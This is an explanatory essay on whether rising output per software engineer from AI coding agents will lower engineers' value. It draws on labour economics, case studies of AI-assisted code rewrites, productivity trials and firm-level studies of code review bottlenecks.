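# Does rising output per software engineer mean that engineers will be worth less?

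## The argument from higher output to lower value

Until recently, software engineers typed nearly all of their code themselves. AI assistants began to change that by suggesting the next lines as an engineer works. GitHub Copilot, one of the best known, went on sale to large companies in January 2023. Coding agents came next. They plan, write, run and revise code over many steps with limited human input. An engineer who directs a few agents can produce much more code than the same engineer could in 2022, but people who agree on this draw opposite conclusions about what engineers will be worth.

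The pessimistic conclusion rests on a short argument:

1. With AI tools, one engineer can do what a team used to do.
2. The amount of software that people want is roughly fixed.
3. So employers need fewer engineers.
4. So each engineer is worth less.

Some large employers now make the opening claim themselves. On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that one or two people were increasingly finishing in a week what dozens would once have needed months to build. On the Meta call three months earlier, he had credited such projects to "a single very talented person". Zuckerberg chose these examples, and they describe the best cases, which may be far from the typical engineer. The April call also shows that little follows from the claim alone. Meta said that it would cut its workforce in May, and Zuckerberg said that the company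 would take on many new projects and build more than it ever had. Susan Li, the finance chief, said that a leaner company would help to offset Meta's heavy investment spending, a reason for the cut that is unrelated to how much one engineer can produce.

Few people openly defend the claim that the amount of software wanted is fixed, but people tend to assume it without saying so. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, said in an April 2026 podcast interview (transcribed by StationLM) that we may have hit "peak programmer", since it now takes fewer programmers "to do the same amount of work". When output per programmer rises, the same work takes fewer programmers almost by definition, but the profession shrinks only if the amount of work stays the same.

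Economists call the general form of this assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed quantity of work. In *Software Engineers and Automation*, Erik Bernhardsson (writing as erikbern, 2015) suspected that this fallacy lay behind predictions that programmers would become obsolete. He thought software could be used perhaps 100 times as much as it was, and blamed the gap on the cost of engineers. But the hundredfold figure is a guess, and the fallacy concerns whole economies, whereas demand for a single product can run out. The labour economist David Autor gives the example of farming in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). American farms became vastly more productive during the twentieth century, but households spent a shrinking share of their income on food, and agriculture's share of the US workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent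 in 2000. Whether demand for software is limited in the same way is an empirical question.

### Assumptions that usually go unstated

Even if the amount of software were fixed, more code per engineer would make engineers cheaper only if the extra code became finished software and writing code made up most of the job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that gains in coding productivity did not fully carry through to software output. For coding agents, it traced the shortfall to code review, where human colleagues check each change. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) denies that writing code makes up most of the job.

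The argument also treats engineers as interchangeable, so that a change in one engineer's worth applies to all of them. It assumes that engineers whom employers no longer need will compete for the same jobs as those who remain. They push down the pay of those who remain only if they do, and they will compete less if other industries want them. If AI tools let many more people build software, pay could fall even while demand for software booms.

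### Four meanings of value

"Worth less" can refer to pay per engineer, the number of engineers employed, the profession's total pay, or an individual's bargaining position, meaning how much an employer would lose by doing without that person. These can move in opposite directions. For example, a profession of 100 engineers who earn $150,000 each has a total pay of $15 million. If 60 remain and earn $200,000 each, pay per engineer has risen by a third, but employment has fallen by 40 percent and total pay by 20 percent. If the profession instead grows to 150 engineers who earn $120,000 each, pay per engineer has fallen by 20 percent, but employment has risen by 50 percent and total pay by 20 percent.

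Meta reported a mild divergence of this kind in April 2026. Its headcount had fallen 1 percent over the quarter, but it spent more on employee compensation than a year earlier. The company attributed the increase to the technical staff it had hired, particularly AI specialists.

An engineer's bargaining position can change before their pay does. In *You have to beat the models at something*, the engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) judges engineers by "value over replacement", meaning how much more they bring in than an average engineer would in the same job. The replacement used to be another person on a similar salary. Goedecke argues that for writing code, it is now an AI subscription at about a hundred dollars a month, and an engineer has to be able to justify being paid a hundred or a thousand times more.

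### The economic terms

Demand for engineers is a *derived demand*, because it exists only where buyers want what engineers make. A bank, for example, hires app developers because its customers want a banking app. The most an employer will pay for one more engineer is that engineer's *marginal revenue product*, the extra revenue the hire brings in. If an eleventh engineer would add features that earn $200,000 a year, the firm gains by hiring at $150,000 but loses at $250,000.

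Claims about AI and productivity usually concern average output per worker, but pay depends on marginal output, meaning what one additional worker adds. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson write that the two usually move together, though no theory guarantees it, and that automation widens the gap between them.

The *price elasticity of demand* for software is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If a web agency cuts its prices by 1 percent and sells 2 percent more websites, demand for its websites has an elasticity of 2.

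The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. Two inputs are *complements* if it is below 1 and *substitutes* if it is above 1. It is high between AI-written and hand-written tests if either will do, and close to zero between AI-written code and human reviewers at a bank whose rules require a person to approve every change. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, a 2015 reply to an earlier paper by Autor, uses a more direct test, under which two inputs are complements only if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. A rise in the average product does not show that they are complements. More AI-written code makes an additional reviewer more useful when reviewers are scarce, but it makes an additional person who only writes code from detailed instructions less useful. The two definitions can disagree, and the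 one based on marginal product is closer to what sets pay.

The cotton trade shows how quickly machines can go from raising demand for a group of workers to replacing them. New machines cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 hours by 1795. The abundance of cheap yarn created well-paid work for handloom weavers, who turned it into cloth. Power looms then took over the weaving, and according to Acemoglu and Johnson, the handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

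### Ten engineers who become five times as productive

Suppose a firm employs ten engineers at $150,000 each, and each finishes ten features a year, 100 in all. New tools raise each engineer's output to 50 features a year. To keep the example simple, the tools cost nothing, all features take equal work, and pay doesn't change.

| Features the firm now wants per year | Engineers it needs | Its total pay for engineers |
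|---|---|---|
| 100 (the same as before) | 2 | $0.3 million |
| 500 (five times as many) | 10 | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 (ten times as many) | 20 | $3 million |

If the firm still wants only 100 features, eight engineers lose their jobs, even though average output per engineer has risen fivefold. A third engineer would have nothing to build that the firm could sell, so that engineer's marginal revenue product is zero. If the firm wants 500 features, all ten engineers stay. An engineer on GoDaddy's company blog has roughly this case in mind when saying that a firm can now have ten "10X engineers" in place of ten ordinary ones. If the firm wants 1,000 features, it has to hire ten more engineers, and if many firms do the same at once, they will bid up pay.

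What the firm wants depends in turn on what the extra features earn. Before the tools arrived, an engineer built ten features a year that earned $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total. The same engineer now builds 50. If each earns $6,000, they bring in $300,000, but if each earns $2,000, they bring in only $100,000, which is less than the engineer's salary. After this fivefold rise in output, the engineer is worth more to the firm only if the price of a feature stays above $4,000, a fifth of the old price, and competitors with the same tools will be pushing that price down.

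Bank tellers are the standard example of demand growing enough to preserve jobs. Cash machines helped to cut the number of tellers per US branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. They also made branches cheaper to run, and banks, which deregulation had freed to expand, increased the number of urban branches by more than 40 percent. Drawing on work by the economist James Bessen, Autor reports that teller employment rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Autor warns against treating the case as typical. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI also fills jobs. Unemployment in the simulation rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5 and by less than one point when it was 4 or 8.

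### Falls, rises or splits

People who think engineers' value will fall reason, like Hansson, that the profession can do its present work with fewer people and so will employ fewer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of heavy job losses across white-collar work.

In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss, who writes as Seldo (2026), expects demand for software developers to continue, though in a much-changed job, because there is "no upper bound to how much software we need". Voss argues that dentists and schools have terrible websites because they cannot afford better ones at current prices. Voss acknowledges that the forecast depends heavily on this premise, and says that readers who reject it probably think the profession is doomed. In *Jevons paradox*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) raised a similar possibility, that cheaper code might increase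 demand for custom software so much that employers would find it easier to justify hiring engineers.

Others expect the effect to differ between kinds of engineer. Florian Herrengt (2026), in *AI is removing the middle class of software engineering*, describes teams merging thousands of lines of AI-written code that no one on the team understands, and concludes that AI makes projects with a weak engineering culture fail much faster. Chris Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, writes that the gap between good and poor engineers has never seemed bigger. Hiring data also offer some support for a split. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired fewer junior software engineers and about as many experienced ones as before.

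Hansson and Goedecke disagree less than they seem to, because Hansson is talking about how many programmers there will be and Goedecke about what an individual can bargain for. Both could be right if the engineers who remain earn more than they do today.

### Kent Beck's "Programming Deflation"

In the essay *Programming Deflation*, Kent Beck, the programmer who created the development method Extreme Programming, assumes that AI is steadily reducing the money, skill and time that software requires. He explains how this supports both a gloomy forecast for programmers and a hopeful one. The substitution effect implies fewer programmers, because machines do work that people did, while the Jevons paradox implies more. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that greater efficiency would lead people to use more coal, because making coal cheaper to use would create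 many new uses for it.

Beck asks whether both can be right. They can, because the net change in jobs combines the two effects, and which is larger depends on how many features the firm wants. In the ten-engineer firm, substitution removes eight of the jobs needed to produce the original 100 features. Demand for additional features then adds eight jobs if the firm wants 500 in total, eighteen if it wants 1,000, and none if it wants no more than before.

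Beck also considers timing, which the example leaves out. If software will be cheaper next year, buyers have a reason to wait, much as shoppers may put off purchases when prices are falling across an economy. Suppose a program costs $100,000 today and will cost $50,000 in a year. A buyer who expects it to earn less than $50,000 in that year does better to wait. Beck thinks buyers will often try things now anyway, because an experiment costs next to nothing. That seems right for prototypes, but less obviously so for a bank deciding whether to replace its core systems.

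Beck's comparison with publishing supports optimism less than it seems to. Publishing was expensive in 1995 and then became free, and the amount of content grew enormously. But the amount of content doesn't measure what writers earn from it. Beck also expects everyone to become a developer, which would increase both the demand for software and the number of people who can make it.

He himself concludes that value will move away from writing code and towards understanding, judgement and making many cheap pieces of software work together. He advises programmers to build those skills without trying to predict which future they will get. This is sensible career advice, but it doesn't settle whether engineers as a whole will be worth less, because judgement will command high pay only as long as few other people, and few machines, can supply it.

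Whether higher output lowers engineers' value depends on how much one engineer can produce alone, how much of the extra code becomes finished software, and how much demand for software grows as its price falls. It also depends on what happens to pay when AI takes over part of a job, which tasks still need an engineer, who else can do those tasks, and who keeps the gain. Changes in hiring, employment and pay since 2025 reflect the combined effect of these factors so far, along with everything else that has affected the industry.

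## How much one engineer can now produce alone

The *productivity ceiling* is the most that one engineer can produce in a given time, working alone with the best tools. It is far above what a typical engineer produces. Engineers' own accounts of unusually large projects they have finished give an idea of the ceiling, while estimates of the typical gain come from trials and surveys.

### Two large rewrites

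The best-documented projects of 2026 are rewrites, in which engineers translate a working program into another programming language. Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator moved it from the language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that one engineer ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. The AI usage cost about $165,000 at list prices.

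Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then did a trial run on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. None of the new code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through Bun's tests until every one passed on all six platforms. Sumner mostly monitored the output and, when something went wrong, changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Willison (2026) called this "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and probably few engineers could have run it.

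Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the port. That is roughly 750 working days, compared with 11 for one engineer, so output per engineer rose almost 70 times. The cost fell by much less, about 60 percent. At the $150,000 salary used in the ten-engineer example, three engineers would cost $450,000 for the year, while the port cost about $172,000, including 11 days of one engineer's pay.

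Both figures make the port look somewhat better than it was. They leave out later work, including 11 rounds of security review and repairing 19 faults that the port introduced. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude. And the team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, so the port didn't save three engineers a year of work. The research institute Epoch AI makes this point about similar estimates. If some of the code would have been too expensive to write without AI, the time it would have taken overstates the gain in productivity.

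GitHub's rebuild of the software behind its Copilot agent was larger and slower. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, drove most of the work. He estimated that it took around $120,000 in AI usage and roughly three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

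GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this only narrowly true, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new code to other software. The three weeks therefore understate the human labour. Toub replaced the old program piece by piece, in 128 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), while the rest of the team kept adding features. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub as saying that agents "made an entire category of project feasible".

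AI bills can go much higher. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes three developers who ran up a bill of $1.3 million in 30 days by keeping about a hundred agents running. That is about $435,000 per developer, or 35 times the monthly pay of an engineer on $150,000 a year. The most an engineer can produce therefore depends on the employer's budget as well as on the engineer.

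### Why rewrites suit coding agents

In both projects, an existing program defined correct behaviour, and existing tests could check the new version against it. Bun's tests were especially useful because they are written in TypeScript, a different language from Bun, so the same tests could be run on both the Zig version and the Rust version. They make over a million checks. An agent that broke something usually got a failed test within minutes or hours, and could try again without asking anyone what the program was supposed to do.

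Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, and some of Bun's 19 faults are of this kind. In one case, a line that checked for errors also added a file to a list. Zig ran the whole line in every version of the program. Rust drops such checks from the version that users receive, so the file was never added and a feature for web developers stopped working in some projects. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost identical, and the versions that developers use for testing worked correctly.

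A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing the company's C and C++ code. Van Deursen argues in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* that it is dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers can modernise a program of several million lines in months. Sumner's port of Bun went faster than Microsoft's target, so the pace is possible. But Sumner had created Bun and could test almost all of it. Many older systems have far weaker tests, and a bank with a forty-year-old payments system may no longer have the original engineers either.

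### New products

Engineer's Codex predicts that agents will help less with new products, because no existing program defines the right result. Someone has to decide how the product should work and which features it should have, often by trial and error. Michels and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, that gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse in mature programs. They acknowledge that no study they reviewed was designed to test this.

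These views can be reconciled. Michels and colleagues also argue that AI does best when its work can be checked against a complete specification. Bun is a mature program, but its tests record an unusual amount of what it has to do. In many mature programs, much of that knowledge is known only to the maintainers, so agents cannot consult it. New software has no such hidden requirements, so agents can write it quickly, but deciding what to write still takes human time.

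Small teams have used AI agents to build substantial new products. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that went from an empty code repository to a worldwide release in about four and a half months. The product carries out multi-step office tasks for its users. Agents wrote most of the code, while the engineers wrote specifications, set security boundaries and reviewed the riskier changes. *Harness Engineering* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a product that three engineers started in August 2025 and that grew to about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. OpenAI estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither product was the work of one person.

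Pull requests in these accounts also vary so much in size that comparing their number across teams is almost useless for judging who produced more. On one day in October 2026, nine Copilot Cowork engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, or about 135 each, while OpenAI's engineers averaged 3.5 a day. Toub's entire port took 128, fewer than the average Copilot Cowork engineer merged on that one day.

### Why a lone engineer may gain more than a team

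People who build something together have to keep each other informed. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if each of *n* people has to coordinate with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them. A person working alone has none, a team of five has 10, and a team of ten has 45.

Suppose each pair of engineers on a team spends one hour of a 40-hour week coordinating. In a team of ten, each engineer then coordinates for 9 hours and builds for 31. If new tools make building five times as fast, the same building takes 6.2 hours. If coordination still takes 9 hours, the week's work now takes 15.2 hours, so the team becomes 2.6 times as fast. An engineer working alone has no one to coordinate with and becomes five times as fast.

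| People | Links | Weekly hours each person spent coordinating before the tools | Gain when building becomes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 times |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 2.6 times |

The team of ten still produces about four times as much as the lone engineer, down from nearly eight times as much before the tools.

This result depends on coordination growing with the amount the team builds. If ten engineers need the same meetings no matter how much they produce, they gain fivefold too. Real teams probably fall in between, and they can divide the work so that most members rarely need to talk to each other. OpenAI's team was surprised that its throughput rose as it grew from three engineers to seven.

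Agents can also get in each other's way. If Sumner's 64 agents had all needed to coordinate with each other, there would have been 2,016 pairs to coordinate. Early in the port, some agents ran commands that disturbed files others were working on. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, where they followed the same written guides. This replaced most of the coordination with rules that one person could set.

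### One-person software companies

If one engineer can build a whole product, they might also be able to run a whole software company alone. Launches are weak evidence of this, because they show only that someone finished a program. Revenue shows that customers will pay for the program, and the sale of the company shows that a buyer thinks it is worth owning. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said in March 2025 that AI had written almost all of the software at a quarter of the start-ups in its latest group. That figure doesn't measure how much the start-ups earned or how many people they needed.

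Better evidence comes from June 2025, when the web-design company Wix agreed to pay about $80 million for Base44, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. Maor Shlomo had started Base44 alone months before, though it had eight employees by the time of the sale. Bun grew similarly but over a longer period. Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, before AI models could write code of this kind, and had a team by the time Anthropic bought it.

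So an exceptional engineer could build a valuable product alone even before coding agents, and agents have probably made this faster and more common. But both companies had grown beyond one person by the time they were sold. A coding agent reduces the time it takes to build a product much more than the time it takes to find customers and look after them.

### The typical gain

Porting half a million lines in 11 days is not typical engineering work. The best-known measurement of AI's effect on more ordinary work comes from METR (2025), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. It ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they already knew well. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with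 a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR worried at the time that people would read this as evidence that AI tools were not useful in general.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) ran a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4 percent less time. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the recruits, so a small slowdown is possible for both groups.

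METR reports the first of these figures as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The minus sign refers to the time taken, so the follow-up estimate for the original developers was 18 percent less time. The earlier estimate was 19 percent more time, so the direction changed, although Michels and colleagues write that the follow-up left the estimate essentially unchanged.

The true gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and only very weak evidence of the size of the gain. Among the developers who took part, the speedup seems to have varied moderately. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late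 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

Surveys give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, meaning work that they, their team or their managers would find valuable. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, an engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour, when it would have taken ten hours by hand, has worked ten times as fast. If the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of the engineer's normal work, the engineer has produced twice as much value in that hour.

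Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked at seven survey respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

A typical gain of somewhat less than twofold in early 2026 seems consistent with this evidence, but that is a rough guess. Both trials and the survey predate the model that Sumner used, so the typical gain may well be higher now. It is still likely to be far below the ceiling, and below the growth in the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher there gets more than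 twice as much done, though some colleagues dispute the assumptions behind the calculation. Kwa also cautioned that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

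## How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Code earns nothing until it is part of a program that people can use. Before that, someone has to check it, combine it with colleagues' work and decide the result is ready. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain at one stage of production that carries over to the next. If engineers write 100 percent more code but finish only 20 percent more software, pass-through is 20 percent.

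### From a line of code to a release

Suppose a bank wants its app to let customers freeze a lost card. An engineer changes perhaps 200 *lines of code* in six *files*. Each set of related changes that the engineer saves, with a short description, is a *commit*. When the feature seems complete, the engineer opens a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to check the commits and merge them into the main version of the program. A *repository* holds the program's code and its history, and researchers often count it as one project. Customers get the feature with the next *release*, a numbered, packaged version of the program with a list of changes.

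AI can write the 200 lines in minutes, but a colleague still has to notice, for example, that freezing a card must not block a refund already on its way. Someone also has to decide whether the feature is ready for customers.

### Gains at each stage

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how activity at each of these stages changed after more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub adopted AI tools. They distinguish autocomplete, as in early versions of GitHub Copilot, from two kinds of agent. Supervised agents edit and run code while the developer watches. Unsupervised agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. The table shows the average rise in a developer's weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

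| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by about 180 percent, projects by about 50 percent and releases by about 30 percent. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. They are probably describing the work in the table's top rows, such as commits, but customers see only the releases in the bottom row.

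The last column adds up estimates for different groups of developers, and nobody observed the same developers going through all three steps. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from developers who adopted agents in 2025.

### How the study was done, and its limits

Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study, pairing each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. By 2025, many developers who showed no public sign of using AI were probably using it privately, so comparing adopters with apparent non-adopters from the same period would have been misleading. The study compared each developer with that developer's own average over the preceding weeks, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the tool. The two groups followed parallel trends before adoption,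 which supports the comparison.

But developers may adopt a tool just as a busy project begins, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. To estimate this bias, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products that contain no AI. Commits jumped after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, but the jump soon faded. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, commits settled about 23 percent higher. That figure may overstate the bias, since Docker may make people more productive. It is much smaller than the 109 percent gain in commits for supervised agents, but about as large as the 20 percent gain in releases, so the gain in releases is less certain. It also varies widely by tool, from 29 percent for people who adopted Claude Code to about zero for those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

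The averages also give an occasional hobbyist the same weight as a full-time engineer. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers, who had been making fewer than one a week. They rose by 62 percent among the most active quarter, who had been making about 21 a week. Weighting each quarter by the commits it was already making lowers the overall rise from 109 percent to roughly 70 percent.

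The measures themselves also have limits. AI tends to write wordier code than people do, so some of the extra lines were never useful, and their disappearance at later stages is no loss. The release count can miss real gains, because a team that publishes a new version every month makes twelve releases a year whether each contains ten improvements or thirty. "Projects" means the number of repositories a developer worked on in a week, not the number of projects finished. The data cover only public repositories, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

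A blog review of the paper, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects that software development is not a conveyor belt and that one commit routinely changes fifty files. The reviewer still finds the sequence useful because it shows where people check and coordinate the work.

### A formula for pass-through

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines two inputs, the work that arrives from the stage before and the human effort spent at the stage itself. Reviewing a pull request, for instance, takes both the code and a reviewer's time. If AI multiplies the incoming work by *A* while human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

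[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between incoming work and human effort, and θ is the percentage by which the stage's output would initially rise if incoming work grew by 1 percent. The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes ρ about −3.

With θ = 0.5 as an illustration, code and review start out equally important. With ten times as much code, *A*^ρ is 10^(−3), or 0.001. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.5005, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.2595, or about 26 percent more output. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the result is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.2599, which is barely higher because the extra code has to wait for reviewers who are already fully occupied.

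The answer depends heavily on σ, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| σ | Output with twice the code | With ten times the code | With unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.39 times | 2.55 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times | no limit |

So the accuracy of the 0.25 estimate matters. The researchers got it by finding the values of σ and θ that best reproduce the autocomplete results, assuming that both are the same at every stage. Their best fit has θ at 0.75. Starting from the measured 228 percent rise in lines of code, the formula then gives rises of 54 percent for files (51 measured), 30 percent for commits (36), 19 percent for pull requests (11), 13 percent for projects (14) and 9 percent for releases (10). The fit is reasonable, but the researchers adjusted two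 numbers to match only five results. They call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive.

The model also leaves out that engineers can spend the time they save on other stages. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software. If an engineer spends 30 percent of the week on it and AI reduces that to zero, moving all the saved time to the remaining work raises output to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times what it was. That is more than 1.26 times, but still far less than ten.

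### Agents help at later stages too

Autocomplete speeds up only the typing of code. If that code must then pass through five later stages at which people work no faster than before, the fitted values imply that even unlimited code would raise releases by just over 9 percent. By this estimate, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain in releases that faster typing could.

Supervised agents raised releases by about 20 percent, which is above the model's upper limit for a tool that only writes lines of code. They also raised files, commits and pull requests by far more than the model predicts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help directly with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Unsupervised agents open pull requests themselves, which probably explains why pull requests rose by more than twice as much as commits. The bottleneck is therefore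 moving to later stages, closer to the customer, and the researchers expect pass-through to improve if AI takes over more of those stages. An estimate of σ based on the autocomplete of 2022 reflects the process as it was then, and firms have been changing it since.

### Completed work inside firms

Most engineers work on private code for an employer, and the best evidence about them comes from Chen and Stratton. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of the study covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some take much longer than others over security checks and legal approval. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted the tools with firms that had not yet adopted them or never did.

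After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects, of 12, 9 and 5 percent respectively, and of these only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

The researchers measured finished work using Jira, a program in which teams list what they have to do. A Jira "issue" is one piece of work, such as repairing a login page, and a team normally closes it when the new code goes into use. An "epic" is a whole feature or project. Closed issues are a better measure of output than releases, because a team that completes more work between releases will close more issues. Agents had a small positive effect on the numbers of issues and epics closed, but neither effect was statistically significant.

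Output may still have risen by 5 or 10 percent, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Even a 12 percent rise would be only about half the 23 percent rise in pull requests, and the true share is probably lower. Teams might also have started taking on bigger issues, which would hide a gain. The researchers checked this by predicting how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

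The researchers blame code review because, after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Engineers were submitting more work, and each piece needed more attention.

Jellyfish suggested two other explanations when it wrote about an early version of the study. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or tidying old code, which is useful but doesn't close more issues, and cautious firms may use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. Both explanations seem plausible, and neither conflicts with a bottleneck in review. If the first is right, the number of issues closed understates what firms gained.

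The researchers revised the study in November 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms through August 2026. Woodruff had argued that developers now produce code faster than they can read it, and thinks the new data support that view.

### What the employment estimates rule out

Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. Their best estimate is that agents had about zero effect on a firm's total workforce, and they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent. Their estimate of the effect on the number of engineers is also about zero, but it is much less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8 percent.

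The second result is easy to overstate, because the study's range includes a firm with 1,000 engineers losing 130 of them because of AI. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that firms quickly cut a quarter of their engineers after adopting agents, but it can't distinguish between no cuts and cuts of one in ten.

The method also compares firms that adopted agents with firms that didn't, so it would miss any reluctance to hire that the arrival of AI caused equally in both groups. The data end in March 2026, and firms may need more time to change how many people they employ.

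### Why a little more code can mean a much longer wait

Review can hold up a team even when reviewers have some time to spare. Suppose one reviewer needs exactly one hour per pull request, and pull requests arrive at random, averaging eight every ten working hours. The standard formula for such a queue gives an average wait of two hours before review begins. If AI raises arrivals to 9.5 every ten hours, an increase of 19 percent, the average wait rises to 9.5 hours. If arrivals average more than ten, the queue keeps growing.

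Waits can lengthen even if the number of pull requests stays the same. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) argues that AI shortens the average task but makes very long ones more common. Suppose that nine in ten reviews now take only half an hour, because the code is clean and well described, while the tenth takes five hours, because the code looks right but isn't. The average review time falls slightly, to 57 minutes. But with eight arrivals in every ten hours, the average wait rises from 2 hours to about 4.5, because every pull request behind a difficult review has to wait for it to finish.

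### A company that doubled its pull requests

One company gained far more from AI than the average firm in the Jellyfish data. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

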